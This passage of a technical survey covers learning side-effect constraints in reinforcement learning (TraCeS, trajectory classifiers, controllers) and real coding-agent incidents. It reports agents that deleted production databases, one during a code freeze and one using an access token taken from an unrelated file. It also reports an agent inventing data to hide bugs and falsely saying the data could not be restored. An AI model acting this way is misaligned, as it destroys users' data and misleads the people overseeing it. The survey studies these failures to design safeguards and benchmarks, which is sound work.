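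Two further tests had continuous states and side effects that depended on several steps. In the navigation test, a dirty zone lies between the agent's starting point and its goal. Spending fewer than two steps in the zone causes no side effect, two or three steps cause a mild one, and four or more cause a severe one. In the heating test, the agent controls the warm air going into several connected rooms, and its reward is highest when the rooms are at about 21.75°C. The designer doesn't know that one room contains servers and should stay below 21°C. One step above that temperature is harmless, two or three in a row are a mild side effect, and four or more are severe. In both tests, at least 95% of trajectories had to be free of side effects.

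| Method | Navigation | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | side effects on almost every run | always over the limit |
| Classifier as a black box | never met the limit, and earned less reward than the gradient method | failed to converge in all five training runs |
| Gradients through the classifier | almost always met the limit | met the limit in most training runs |

The classifiers were about 99% accurate, but each learned from almost 200,000 labelled trajectories, which Low and colleagues collected while training an agent that ignored side effects. Labelling that many by hand would be impractical, so this version of the method needs a way to label them automatically.

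Both rules are simple once the relevant facts are labelled. With a labelling function for "in the dirty zone", a five-node counter would be enough for the navigation rule. With one for "server room above 21°C", seven nodes would be enough for the heating rule, to record the current number of consecutive hot steps and the worst category so far. The network had to learn the edges of the zone and the critical temperature from raw numbers, which is probably one reason it needed so much data.

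The navigation result is also weak evidence about memory, because the agent met the limit by avoiding the dirty zone altogether. A fixed penalty for each step in the zone could have had the same effect. The agent has no memory, since its policy chooses each action from the current state alone. It could learn to stay out of the zone, but it couldn't remember whether it had already used its one permitted step. Even with a perfect classifier, such an agent could do no better on the two-puddle road than the car without memory.

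### Turning one verdict into a cost for each step

In *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), a person only says whether a trajectory was acceptable, without naming a category, a cost or a limit. The method has to work out which steps led to the verdict, a problem known as credit assignment.

A recurrent network estimates p<sub>t</sub>, the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable after step t. For a trajectory of three steps,

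p<sub>3</sub> = p<sub>1</sub> × (p<sub>2</sub> / p<sub>1</sub>) × (p<sub>3</sub> / p<sub>2</sub>)

because p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> cancel. If f<sub>1</sub> = p<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>t</sub> / p<sub>t−1</sub> for later steps, the final probability is the product of the factors f<sub>t</sub>. A factor near 1 means that the step made little difference, and a factor near 0 means that it probably made the trajectory unacceptable.

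Most methods for constrained MDPs need costs that add up, so TraCeS takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The cost of step t is

c<sub>t</sub> = −ln f<sub>t</sub>

and the total cost of the trajectory is −ln p<sub>T</sub>, where T is the last step. No factor can exceed 1, so no cost is negative.

Suppose the car in the two-puddle example drives fast through both puddles, and the network gives these estimates:

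| Step | What the car does | Probability still acceptable | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drives fast through puddle A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | drives along a dry road | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | drives fast through puddle B | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The costs add up to 1.66, and e<sup>−1.66</sup> is 0.19, the probability after the last step. If the car had taken puddle A slowly, the fast crossing at B would have had a cost of only about 0.05. A fixed penalty for each state and action would be the same in both cases, but the costs in TraCeS also depend on the network's summary of earlier steps. Low and colleagues give this summary to the policy as well, so the car's actions can depend on what it has already done.

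### What Jensen's inequality adds

The user chooses d, the share of trajectories that should be acceptable. TraCeS therefore needs the average of p<sub>T</sub> over all trajectories to be at least d. But p<sub>T</sub> is a product, and standard methods limit the average of a sum. Jensen's inequality connects the two, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

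ln E[p<sub>T</sub>] ≥ E[ln p<sub>T</sub>] = −E[Σ<sub>t</sub> c<sub>t</sub>]

If the average total cost is at most −ln d, the right-hand side is at least ln d, so the average probability is at least d. With d = 0.9, the limit on the average cost is 0.105. The agent can then learn with an ordinary Lagrangian method.

The new limit is stricter than the one the user asked for. Suppose the network gives 95% of trips a probability of 1 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 0.95, which meets the user's target of 0.9. But each bad trip has a cost of 4.6, so the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit. The agent has to reduce the bad trips to about 2.3%. The limit becomes even stricter as the network's estimated probability for bad trips approaches zero, because their cost keeps growing. Low and colleagues stop this growth by capping the cost of any one step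 at 7.

Low and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two sides of the inequality is at most Var(p<sub>T</sub>) / (2ε²), where ε is the lowest probability the network can give a trajectory. With a cap of 7 per step, ε can be as small as e<sup>−7T</sup>, so the bound is almost uninformative for long trajectories. They acknowledge this and describe the bound as a worst-case diagnostic. The inequality makes the method conservative, provided the network's probabilities are right.

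### Results on twelve tasks

The tests used 12 simulated tasks in which robots run or drive around a course. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot breaks a rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary, and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is acceptable if its total cost is at most 25. A program applied this rule to produce the labels, and the agent never received the costs or the limit.

The table compares TraCeS with a simpler network that estimates a cost for each state and action, plus a limit, from the same kind of labels. The agent in the second column had access to the true costs and the limit.

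| Task | True costs known: reward / cost | Simpler network: reward / cost / labelled trajectories | TraCeS: reward / cost / labelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 40.2 / 25.3 / 12,000 | 43.2 / 16.2 / 5,830 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 15.3 / 44.0 / 12,000 | 15.2 / 11.9 / 4,341 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,624 / 99.7 / 6,000 | 2,373 / 22.4 / 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,620 / 284.2 / 6,000 | 1,611 / 17.1 / 2,993 |
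| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 / 6,000 | 2,211 / 24.1 / 5,735 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | 569 / 13.3 / 6,000 | 568 / 23.3 / 8,832 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while the simpler network did so on only five. TraCeS also used fewer labelled trajectories on ten of the tasks. Even the agent that knew the true costs exceeded the limit on five tasks, which Low and colleagues attribute to the tendency of Lagrangian methods to swing above and below a limit.

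They also tested RLSF, an earlier method that learns from feedback but is given the limit in advance. It stayed under the limit on seven of the eight tasks it could run. On Walker2d, it received more reward than TraCeS (2,798) and its cost was only 0.3, but it used 15,227 labelled trajectories.

These results are averages, and an average below 25 doesn't mean that 90% of trajectories were acceptable. On Walker2d, for example, the average of 24.1 is so close to the limit that many trajectories may have exceeded it. The user's target was for a share of trajectories, which the published tables don't report.

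In the main tests, each trajectory had a label every 5 or 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps labelled every 20 steps had 50 labels. A person would only need to identify the interval in which the trajectory became unacceptable, which is less work than the number of labels suggests. The label counts exclude an existing set of labelled trajectories that the network had already learned from. Without this earlier training, TraCeS still had an average cost below 25 on the four tasks tested. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 trajectories, its average cost was below 25 on two of four tasks, and 26.6 and 50.8 on the others.

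With 1,000 labelled trajectories, again with labels along the way, TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks but often earned less reward. It selected the trajectories whose estimated total cost was most uncertain for labelling. With random selection instead, it went over the limit on two tasks. Wrong labels did more damage on some tasks than on others. On Hopper, the average cost was 33.9 with 5% of the labels wrong and 49.0 with 20% wrong, while on Ant it stayed below 25 in both cases.

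The estimated costs tended to peak near the step where a trajectory's total went over 25. This helps identify when a trajectory became unacceptable, but the earlier violations contributed just as much to the total. Similarly, in the two-puddle example, nearly all the cost is at puddle B, although slowing down at A would also have prevented the violation. The agent has to learn from later costs that crossing A fast leaves it less freedom at B.

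In a small study with human labels, a person watched a simulated two-legged robot and rejected any run in which it fell within 150 steps. The robot learned from these verdicts alone. Each method had three training sessions with 100 labelled trajectories each, and the person judged ten new runs after each session. TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of its 30 runs, RLSF in 15 and the simpler network in 10. With so few runs, the lead over RLSF could easily be due to chance. A fall is also a single visible event, so the study doesn't show whether people can label harm that builds up over time.

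### When later actions can undo the harm

TraCeS assumes that an unacceptable trajectory stays unacceptable whatever the agent does next. This assumption holds for the safety rules that shields enforce, including the two-puddle rule.

But suppose a kitchen robot spills flour and later mops it up. Its owner looks in at step 20 and disapproves, then looks again at step 40 and is satisfied. Since no factor can exceed 1, the network can't estimate a higher probability at step 40 than at step 20. The best fit to these two labels is 0.5 at both steps, so cleaning up doesn't improve the estimate. The robot would learn to avoid spills, but after spilling something it would have no reason to clean up.

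If the owner judges only finished trajectories, the two labels no longer conflict. The network could assign a penalty at the last step only if the flour was still on the floor, provided it could detect that step. However, this removes the labels on intermediate steps, which make it easier to assign credit in long tasks.

The driving rule that Srivastava and colleagues used for mild side effects also violates the assumption. A car that drives fast through puddles on two of its first four steps exceeds the 25% limit. If it then drives six steps on dry roads, the share falls to 20% and the trip is acceptable again.

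The assumption causes a further problem even when it is true. Once the estimated probability is close to zero, further violations hardly change the estimate, so their factors can stay near 1 and their penalties near zero. A car that has already splashed too many people has little reason to slow down for the rest of the trip. The simplest reachability penalty had the same fault once an agent had broken its first vase. Low and colleagues suggest graded labels as future work, which could help by distinguishing bad trajectories from worse ones.

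### Learning limits from comparisons and demonstrations

People may find it easier to compare two trajectories than to judge one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study what happens when an agent learns a cost from comparisons. The usual approach is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is

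1 / (1 + e<sup>C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>2</sub></sup>)

where C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are their total costs. The model is good at learning which trajectory is worse but can misjudge by how much. For example, three trajectories with costs of 10, 12 and 14 have the same order as three with costs of 10, 12 and 80. The averages are 12 and 34, so with a limit of 20 the agent would be safe in one case and unsafe in the other. Very high costs are common in practice, because one collision can leave a robot in a position where it soon has another.

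Li and colleagues therefore also ask whether each trajectory was safe, and train the model to assign unsafe trajectories costs well above the limit instead of just over it. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, the average true cost was 27.0 with the standard model and 18.5 with theirs, and the reward fell only from 24.3 to 23.4. Their method assumes people never make mistakes. It also learns a separate cost for each state and action, so it can't represent the two-puddle rule unless the state records the first crossing.

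Needing a separate safety label is itself a limitation. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that many methods require people to separate safety from success at the task, whereas real preferences often mix several unknown objectives. A passenger who prefers one trip to another may not know whether the splashing or the shorter journey was the reason.

Other methods learn from demonstrations that contain no violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, assume that an expert who passes up reward must have a reason. Their method learns a model of how the environment behaves near the demonstrations, then uses it to generate similar trajectories with more reward. Because the expert didn't take these trajectories, the method treats them as evidence of what the hidden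 constraint forbids. In simulated robot tasks, it was safer than existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset.

However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the constraint applies to each state and action separately. Suppose an expert following the two-puddle rule drives fast at A and slowly at B, but drives fast at B when A is dry. Every demonstration is safe, so such a constraint must allow fast driving at both puddles. The car could then drive fast through both on the same trip, even though the expert never did.

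*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) criticizes methods that score a whole trajectory by multiplying the safety probabilities of its steps. One unfamiliar step can bring the score close to zero, and the agent then gains nothing by returning to safety. TraCeS also uses a product, so this objection applies to it when recovery matters. The paper's method gives the agent the ordinary task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in all other states, so the agent benefits from returning to familiar situations.

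The experiments covered four tasks, each with 40 demonstrations that a person recorded with a keyboard. Costs fell by between 30% and 92% compared with an agent that ignored safety, but the agent became much less useful. In one navigation task, it earned a reward of 5.3 at a cost of 34.2, while the person earned 11.4 at no cost. In two other tasks, its reward was negative. An unfamiliar state isn't necessarily unsafe, and with only 40 demonstrations, many harmless states will be unfamiliar.

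### Choosing between a controller and a network

No published test compares the learned controller with either recurrent network on the same task, so the figures below come from different problems.

| | Learned controller | Trajectory classifier with gradients | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled trajectories | 75 or 300 | almost 200,000 in the continuous tasks | about 1,000 to 9,000, plus earlier training data |
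| What it reads | facts from a labelling function | raw states and actions | raw states and actions |
| States | discrete | discrete or continuous | continuous in the tests |
| Model of the environment | exact probabilities | a model that a computer can differentiate | none, but millions of practice steps |
| Memory in the policy | the controller's node | none | the network's summary |

The controller needs far fewer trajectories than a network, largely because the labelling function already identifies the relevant facts. If a designer can name those facts and the states are discrete, collecting thousands of labels is hard to justify. A network makes more sense when the states are continuous or nobody knows which facts matter. Even then, the raw state has to include the cause of the harm.

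A network's memory can also record finer distinctions than a controller with a few nodes can. For the 25% rule, it could store an approximate running score instead of a small whole number. Its precision is limited, so the score would eventually become inaccurate on very long trips. The extra computation can be small. On two tasks, TraCeS took about 4% longer to train than the same learning algorithm with known costs.

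A designer can inspect a small controller by following a trip from node to node. The numbers in a recurrent network are much harder to follow, although TraCeS partly compensates by assigning a cost to each step. These costs show when the network's estimate changed but not why. The 2023 classifier labels only the whole trajectory, so finding the important steps requires further calculation.

An agent can exploit a network's mistakes just as it can exploit a controller's. The risk is especially clear when the agent uses gradients through the classifier, because it then looks for changes that lower the predicted harm, whether or not they lower the real harm. In the continuous tests, most of the resulting policies were safe when checked against the true rules. TraCeS partly protects against this risk by repeatedly requesting labels for trajectories from the current policy, so people can correct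 mistakes that the agent has begun to exploit. However, the agent causes harm while it is learning, which restricts the method to simulators and settings where mistakes do little harm.

Unlike the linear program, Lagrangian training guarantees at most a local optimum, and if it fails, the designer can't tell whether the limits are impossible to meet or the training went wrong. In the heating task, the black-box version failed in every run, although safe policies existed and the gradient version found them in most of its runs.

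## Coding agents that deleted data in 2025 and 2026

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and call online services, often with the same access rights as the programmer who uses it. Its mistakes can damage real systems, unlike mistakes on the small grids and simulated robots where researchers have mostly tested controllers and trajectory classifiers. In 2025 and 2026, several coding agents deleted data that nobody had asked them to delete.

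### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July 2025, when Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs by inventing data and reports. He then reported that it had deleted the app's live production database during a code freeze, when no changes to the software were allowed.

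According to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. The preview version of the app used the same database as the live version, which Lemkin had not expected. The agent then told him it could not restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

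Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The number of warnings and their wording come from Lemkin's account and from what TechTarget describes as apparent screenshots of the chat. The claim that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing comes only from the agent's own output.

### PocketOS, April 2026

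PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent (the Cursor editor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway one deletion request. The volume, which held the live database, was deleted in nine seconds.

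Railway confirmed the central facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The two accounts differ on other points:

- Crane wrote that the backups went with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps backups offsite.
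- Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

Railway later restored the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, so Crane's description of a permanent loss is out of date.

The details of the staging task come from Crane. The claim that the agent expected the deletion to affect only staging comes from a "confession" the agent wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents can write what a user seems to want. The confession is therefore weak evidence about why the agent acted.

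### Other deletions

In March 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent tried to remove duplicates of his system but destroyed the live site and its database. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish the real system from the duplicates. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that Grigorev's new precautions were backups, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion in Terraform and the cloud service, none of which changed the agent.

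In July 2026, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server. These are press reports of single cases, so they show that newer models still cause such losses but not how often.

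### Unmentioned harm or disobeyed instruction?

An agent may delete data because nobody told it not to. This is a specification gap, and the designer needs to add the missing rule or fact. If the agent deletes data after somebody has forbidden it, the designer needs something outside the model to enforce the rule.

The Replit agent mainly disobeyed instructions, if Lemkin's account of the warnings is right. Lemkin also did not know about the shared database, and his instructions did not mention it. But the freeze covered test data too, so a mistake about which database it was using would not excuse the agent.

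On the published evidence, the PocketOS case is mainly a specification gap, although most reports describe it as disobedience too, as does the agent's confession. The rule quoted in the confession forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the rule's evident purpose but not its wording. Chandler describes the rule as a ban on destructive commands in general, which makes the disobedience look clearer than it was. Crane says that his project had its own safety rules but doesn't quote them separately. No quoted rule covered cloud volumes or tokens from unrelated files, and the agent had not identified the volume as one that served customers.

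The Terraform case seems to have resulted only from missing information about the present. The agent did not know which system was real, and the reports mention no prohibition.

### The code freeze as a controller

A code freeze is a rule about history, because the same database command is acceptable before the freeze and forbidden during it. A controller for this rule needs two nodes, "open" and "frozen", and changes node in only two cases:

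δ(open, freeze) = frozen

δ(frozen, lifted) = open

Every other observation leaves the node unchanged. If the controller works as a shield, the agent can write only when the node is "open". Here is a simplified version of the Replit events:

| Event | Observation | Node afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin and the agent build the app | write | open | allowed |
| Lemkin declares a freeze | freeze | frozen | |
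| Lemkin repeats the warning | freeze | frozen | |
| The agent queries the database and gets nothing back | read | frozen | allowed |
| The agent runs a command that deletes the data | write | frozen | blocked |

The controller would also have blocked the unauthorised code changes that SaaStr describes. A single warning moves it to the "frozen" state, and further warnings leave it there.

The car in the two-puddle example needed a controller because it had no record of its earlier crossings. A coding agent usually has such a record, because the model receives the earlier conversation as part of its input. The Replit agent had probably received at least the latest warnings, so the controller would have helped mainly by enforcing them.

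Only the user should be able to send the "lifted" signal, for example by pressing a button. If a program inferred it from the chat, a message such as "please fix the login page" could end the freeze by accident. The user would also have to lift the freeze before asking the agent to restore lost data, because a rollback is a write.

The same controller would not have helped PocketOS. Nobody had declared a freeze, so the controller would have been in its "open" node when the agent sent the deletion request. A designer could start the controller at "frozen" for everything outside staging and require the user's approval for each write there, but someone would first have to anticipate that the agent might act outside staging.

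### When the labels are wrong

The controller's only input is the output of the labelling function. If an agent runs a script called "test" that empties the database before each test, a labelling function that relies on the script's name will label the action "read", and the controller will allow the deletion. The controller will also allow it if "write" covers only changes to code files, which is a natural reading of "code freeze". A job that the agent scheduled before the freeze can also change data during it, because there is no new action to label.

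The PocketOS deletion shows how hard labelling can be. The agent sent its deletion request with `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, and the word "volumeDelete" appeared only in the body of the message. A labelling function that checks only program names would label this a web request. One that checks the whole message would label it a deletion, but it would have to query Railway to find out whether the volume belonged to staging or production, because the volume's identifier was just a string of letters and digits.

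Even a correct description of a command may omit some of its effects. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause of the September loss in its title. A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, so a deletion command that follows it removes files outside the folder that the user intended or the labelling function accounted for.

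Small error rates add up over a long session. If the labelling function has an independent 5% chance of missing each write, and an agent attempts 20 writes during a freeze, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The true risk may be higher, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token.

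The designer could treat every unknown action as a write. This is safer, but it may block even harmless tests, and a frustrated user may then lift the freeze. Giving the agent a read-only database login is more reliable, because the database rejects every write through that login, whatever the command is called.

Both companies made changes that depend less on labels. Replit separated development databases from production ones and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company extended the delay to requests like the one the agent had sent. The original state stays reachable for those two days, so an undetected deletion does much less harm.

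### Temporal rules for tool calls

A freeze is one of many rules about the order of an agent's actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that checks such rules before each tool call. Its language resembles the temporal logics that planners use, but its conditions refer to tools and their inputs. For example,

Before(read(file = f<sub>1</sub>), True, open(file = f<sub>2</sub>), f<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>2</sub>)

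means that the agent must have opened a file before it reads that file. "True" means that the rule applies to every file.

Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call, with its inputs, its output and relevant facts about the system at the time. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver checks whether the formulas are consistent. If they aren't, the model has to generate a different call. With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the faulty call and have the model generate a new one from there. Commercial services don't provide enough access for that, so Agent-C has to prompt the model again.

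Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One rule barred the agent from showing an order before identifying the customer and confirming that the order was theirs. "Conformance" in the table is the share of runs that followed the rules, and "utility" is the share that completed the task while following them.

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
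|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open models averaged 37.8% conformance on their own. A second language model acting as a judge raised the average to 73.8%, an earlier rule-checking system to 82.3%, and Agent-C to 100%.

The perfect score follows from the design, since no call that breaks a rule can run. It does not measure harms that the rules omit. A run that completes the task by breaking a rule scores zero for utility, so some of the gain in utility may come from runs that would have finished the task anyway and now do so within the rules.

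A code freeze is slightly awkward to express in this language. The obvious rule, "before any write, the user must have lifted the freeze", requires only one lift at any earlier time, so it would still allow writes after the user declared a second freeze. The trace also records tool calls but not the user's messages. The designer could solve both problems by storing the controller's node as a fact about the system and allowing writes only when the node is "open".

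Agent-C also handles duties, such as closing every file after opening it. Like a shield, it can't enforce a duty that has no deadline by blocking calls, so it checks for unmet duties when the agent tries to finish. If it finds one, the run can end with an error and the file still open.

### Do small agents know what their tools do?

Agent-C's designers wrote rules for particular tools. Rules about effects, such as "ask before doing anything irreversible", would cover new tools too, if the agent or the checker knew what each tool did. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested this with EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop. Every tool has one of four labels:

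- **Pure:** it only calculates something.
- **Read:** it looks at data without changing them.
- **Write:** it makes a change that the agent can correct later.
- **Destructive:** it makes a change that nobody can take back, such as deleting an event, making a payment or sending an email.

A run is "effect-safe" if it obeys three history-dependent rules. The user must confirm each destructive action before the agent takes it. The agent must not repeat a write if the repeat would have a further effect, such as creating a duplicate event. It must also read the current data before changing them. A program checks these rules by replaying the run, without a human or a language model as judge.

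By its own account, the PocketOS agent neither asked Crane nor checked what the volume was for, so it would have broken the first and third rules.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After training on correct examples, it made none and completed almost every task. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested it on 547 tasks in the online shop, whose 17 tools had not appeared in training.

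| Training | Office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 74% | 7 |
| Office examples and public data | 99% | 79% | 37 |
| The same, without examples of needless refusals | 99% | 83% | 24 |
| The same, with effects written in the tool descriptions | 99% | 84% | 19 |

Training made the model more capable but less careful in the shop. Every trained version in the first comparison paid without asking in at least 13 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. The trained model had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools, rather than before irreversible actions in general. With the effects written into the descriptions, the count fell from 24 to 19, but the drop was not statistically significant. Unconfirmed calls also rose after training in three other small models, from 1 to 45, 2 to 6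 and 2 to 39.

All four models have at most about 4 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these results how frontier coding agents would behave. But the results are a reason not to rely on a model's habits when it gets new tools. The program that replays the runs uses only the declared effects, and a shield could use the same declarations to block an unconfirmed payment, whatever the tool is called.

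The declarations would have to be right, though. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these marks are only hints. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a count of 98,291 tools in which such marks were common but too coarse to show what a call does. The command line is an extreme case, because a coding agent can use it to list a folder or to delete a company's database.

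### How often agents go beyond the request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured disobedience and harm that the instructions didn't mention under the same conditions. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Each of the 76 scenarios came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. An agent that oversteps has ignored a stated limit in that version and failed to infer one in the other.

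| Model running in Claude Code | Runs that overstepped, limits stated | Runs that overstepped, limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the limits prevented most of the damage in these scenarios, so unstated limits were the larger problem. But Qu and colleagues chose the scenarios by hand, and stating the limits had a much smaller effect in their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and other details. For GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 percentage points in the hand-picked scenarios and 2.6 in the main benchmark.

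The software around the model affected how often agents overstepped even more than the choice of model did. Across the main benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The tests ran with permission checks switched off, so the results don't apply to Claude Code with those checks on. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average (74.8% against 69.9%), which suggests that asking need not make an agent less useful. The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, because in a sample that a person checked, about a quarter of the runs the program flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

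*VeriHarm-Bench* has much higher figures because its tasks were selected for leading agents to cause harm. One model made small, innocent-looking changes to each coding task until another model completed it and caused harm. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the benchmark keeps the 150 with the highest quality scores. In one, the user wants a script that adds one file to another without repeating the text if it runs again. The agent achieves this by emptying the second file. Newer and stronger agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average but only 37% without the harm. Tasks that led weaker models to cause harm therefore had the same effect on stronger ones, but the results don't show that agents cause harm in more than half of ordinary tasks.

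Collections of real failures leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so users can't estimate from them how likely a failure is. Among the failures in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), 75.1% degraded a system and 31.1% lost data, with some doing both.

The office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines unauthorised changes precisely. If W is the set of writes that an agent made and A is the set that the task permits, the unauthorised changes are

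W \ A

meaning everything in W that is not in A. Agents made such changes in about 22% of runs when the item belonged to a group, such as a series of meetings, and 21% when related items were spread across several tools, compared with 9% when it stood alone. The instructions also told every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. Some of these runs may be disobedience, but in others the model may not have noticed the ambiguity.

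This definition ignores order and repetition. If A contains "update the ticket", the update counts as authorised whether the agent makes it before or after the user says to stop. Two identical replies to the same email would count as one element of W. To detect a write that violates a freeze, the benchmark would have to compare each write with what the user permitted at that moment, so it would have to track the controller's current node.

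## Other ways to supply what the objective leaves out

A benchmark can separate authorised changes from unauthorised ones only if somebody has listed what the task permits. The designer of a household robot rarely has such a list but can look for the missing information elsewhere. Alternatively, somebody can change the room so that the robot doesn't need that information.

The earlier box-pushing example is useful for comparing the options. The robot's shortest route takes 20 steps and its clean route takes 24. Suppose the shortest route crosses four squares of rug.

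| Method | What it needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | the stated reward, and the rooms the designer had in mind when writing it | the designer |
| Preferences inferred from the initial state | the state of the room, and a model of how people could have changed it | people who used the room earlier, without meaning to |
| Questions about features | a list of things the robot could change, and answers about a few of them | the user |
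| Learning from comparisons | judgements about which of two runs is better | users or paid raters |
| Written norms | expectations in prose, and a model that knows how the world works | the developer, and everyone whose writing is in the training data |
| Environment shaping | sample runs, and a list of possible changes to the room | whoever controls the room |

### The stated reward as evidence

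*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas a planner normally treats it as the definition. The method assumes that the designer wrote a reward that works well in the environments they had in mind, so the reward is a poor guide to anything those environments didn't contain.

Let φ be the features of a trajectory, such as the number of steps and the number of rug squares crossed, and let w be the weights of a possible true reward. The true value of the trajectory is w·φ. The designer wrote the weights w̃ while thinking of a test environment M̃, where a robot that follows w̃ produces the average features φ̃. The probability that the designer would write w̃ is

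P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where a higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability before seeing the stated reward, and Z(w) adds up the exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and only two reward functions are possible, one that ignores the rug and one that gives a penalty of 5 for each dirty square. The robot assigns them equal probability, β is 0.25, and the designer wrote the one that ignores the rug.

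| Test room | Chance of writing this if the rug doesn't matter | Chance of writing this if it does | Probability that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Rug on the shortest route | 0.73 | 0.018 | 2.4% |

In a room without a rug, both rewards produce the same behaviour, so the designer's choice between them gives no information. If the test room had contained a rug, the stated reward would have sent the robot across it. If the rug mattered, that route would have had a true cost of 40, compared with 24 for the clean route, and a competent designer would have noticed.

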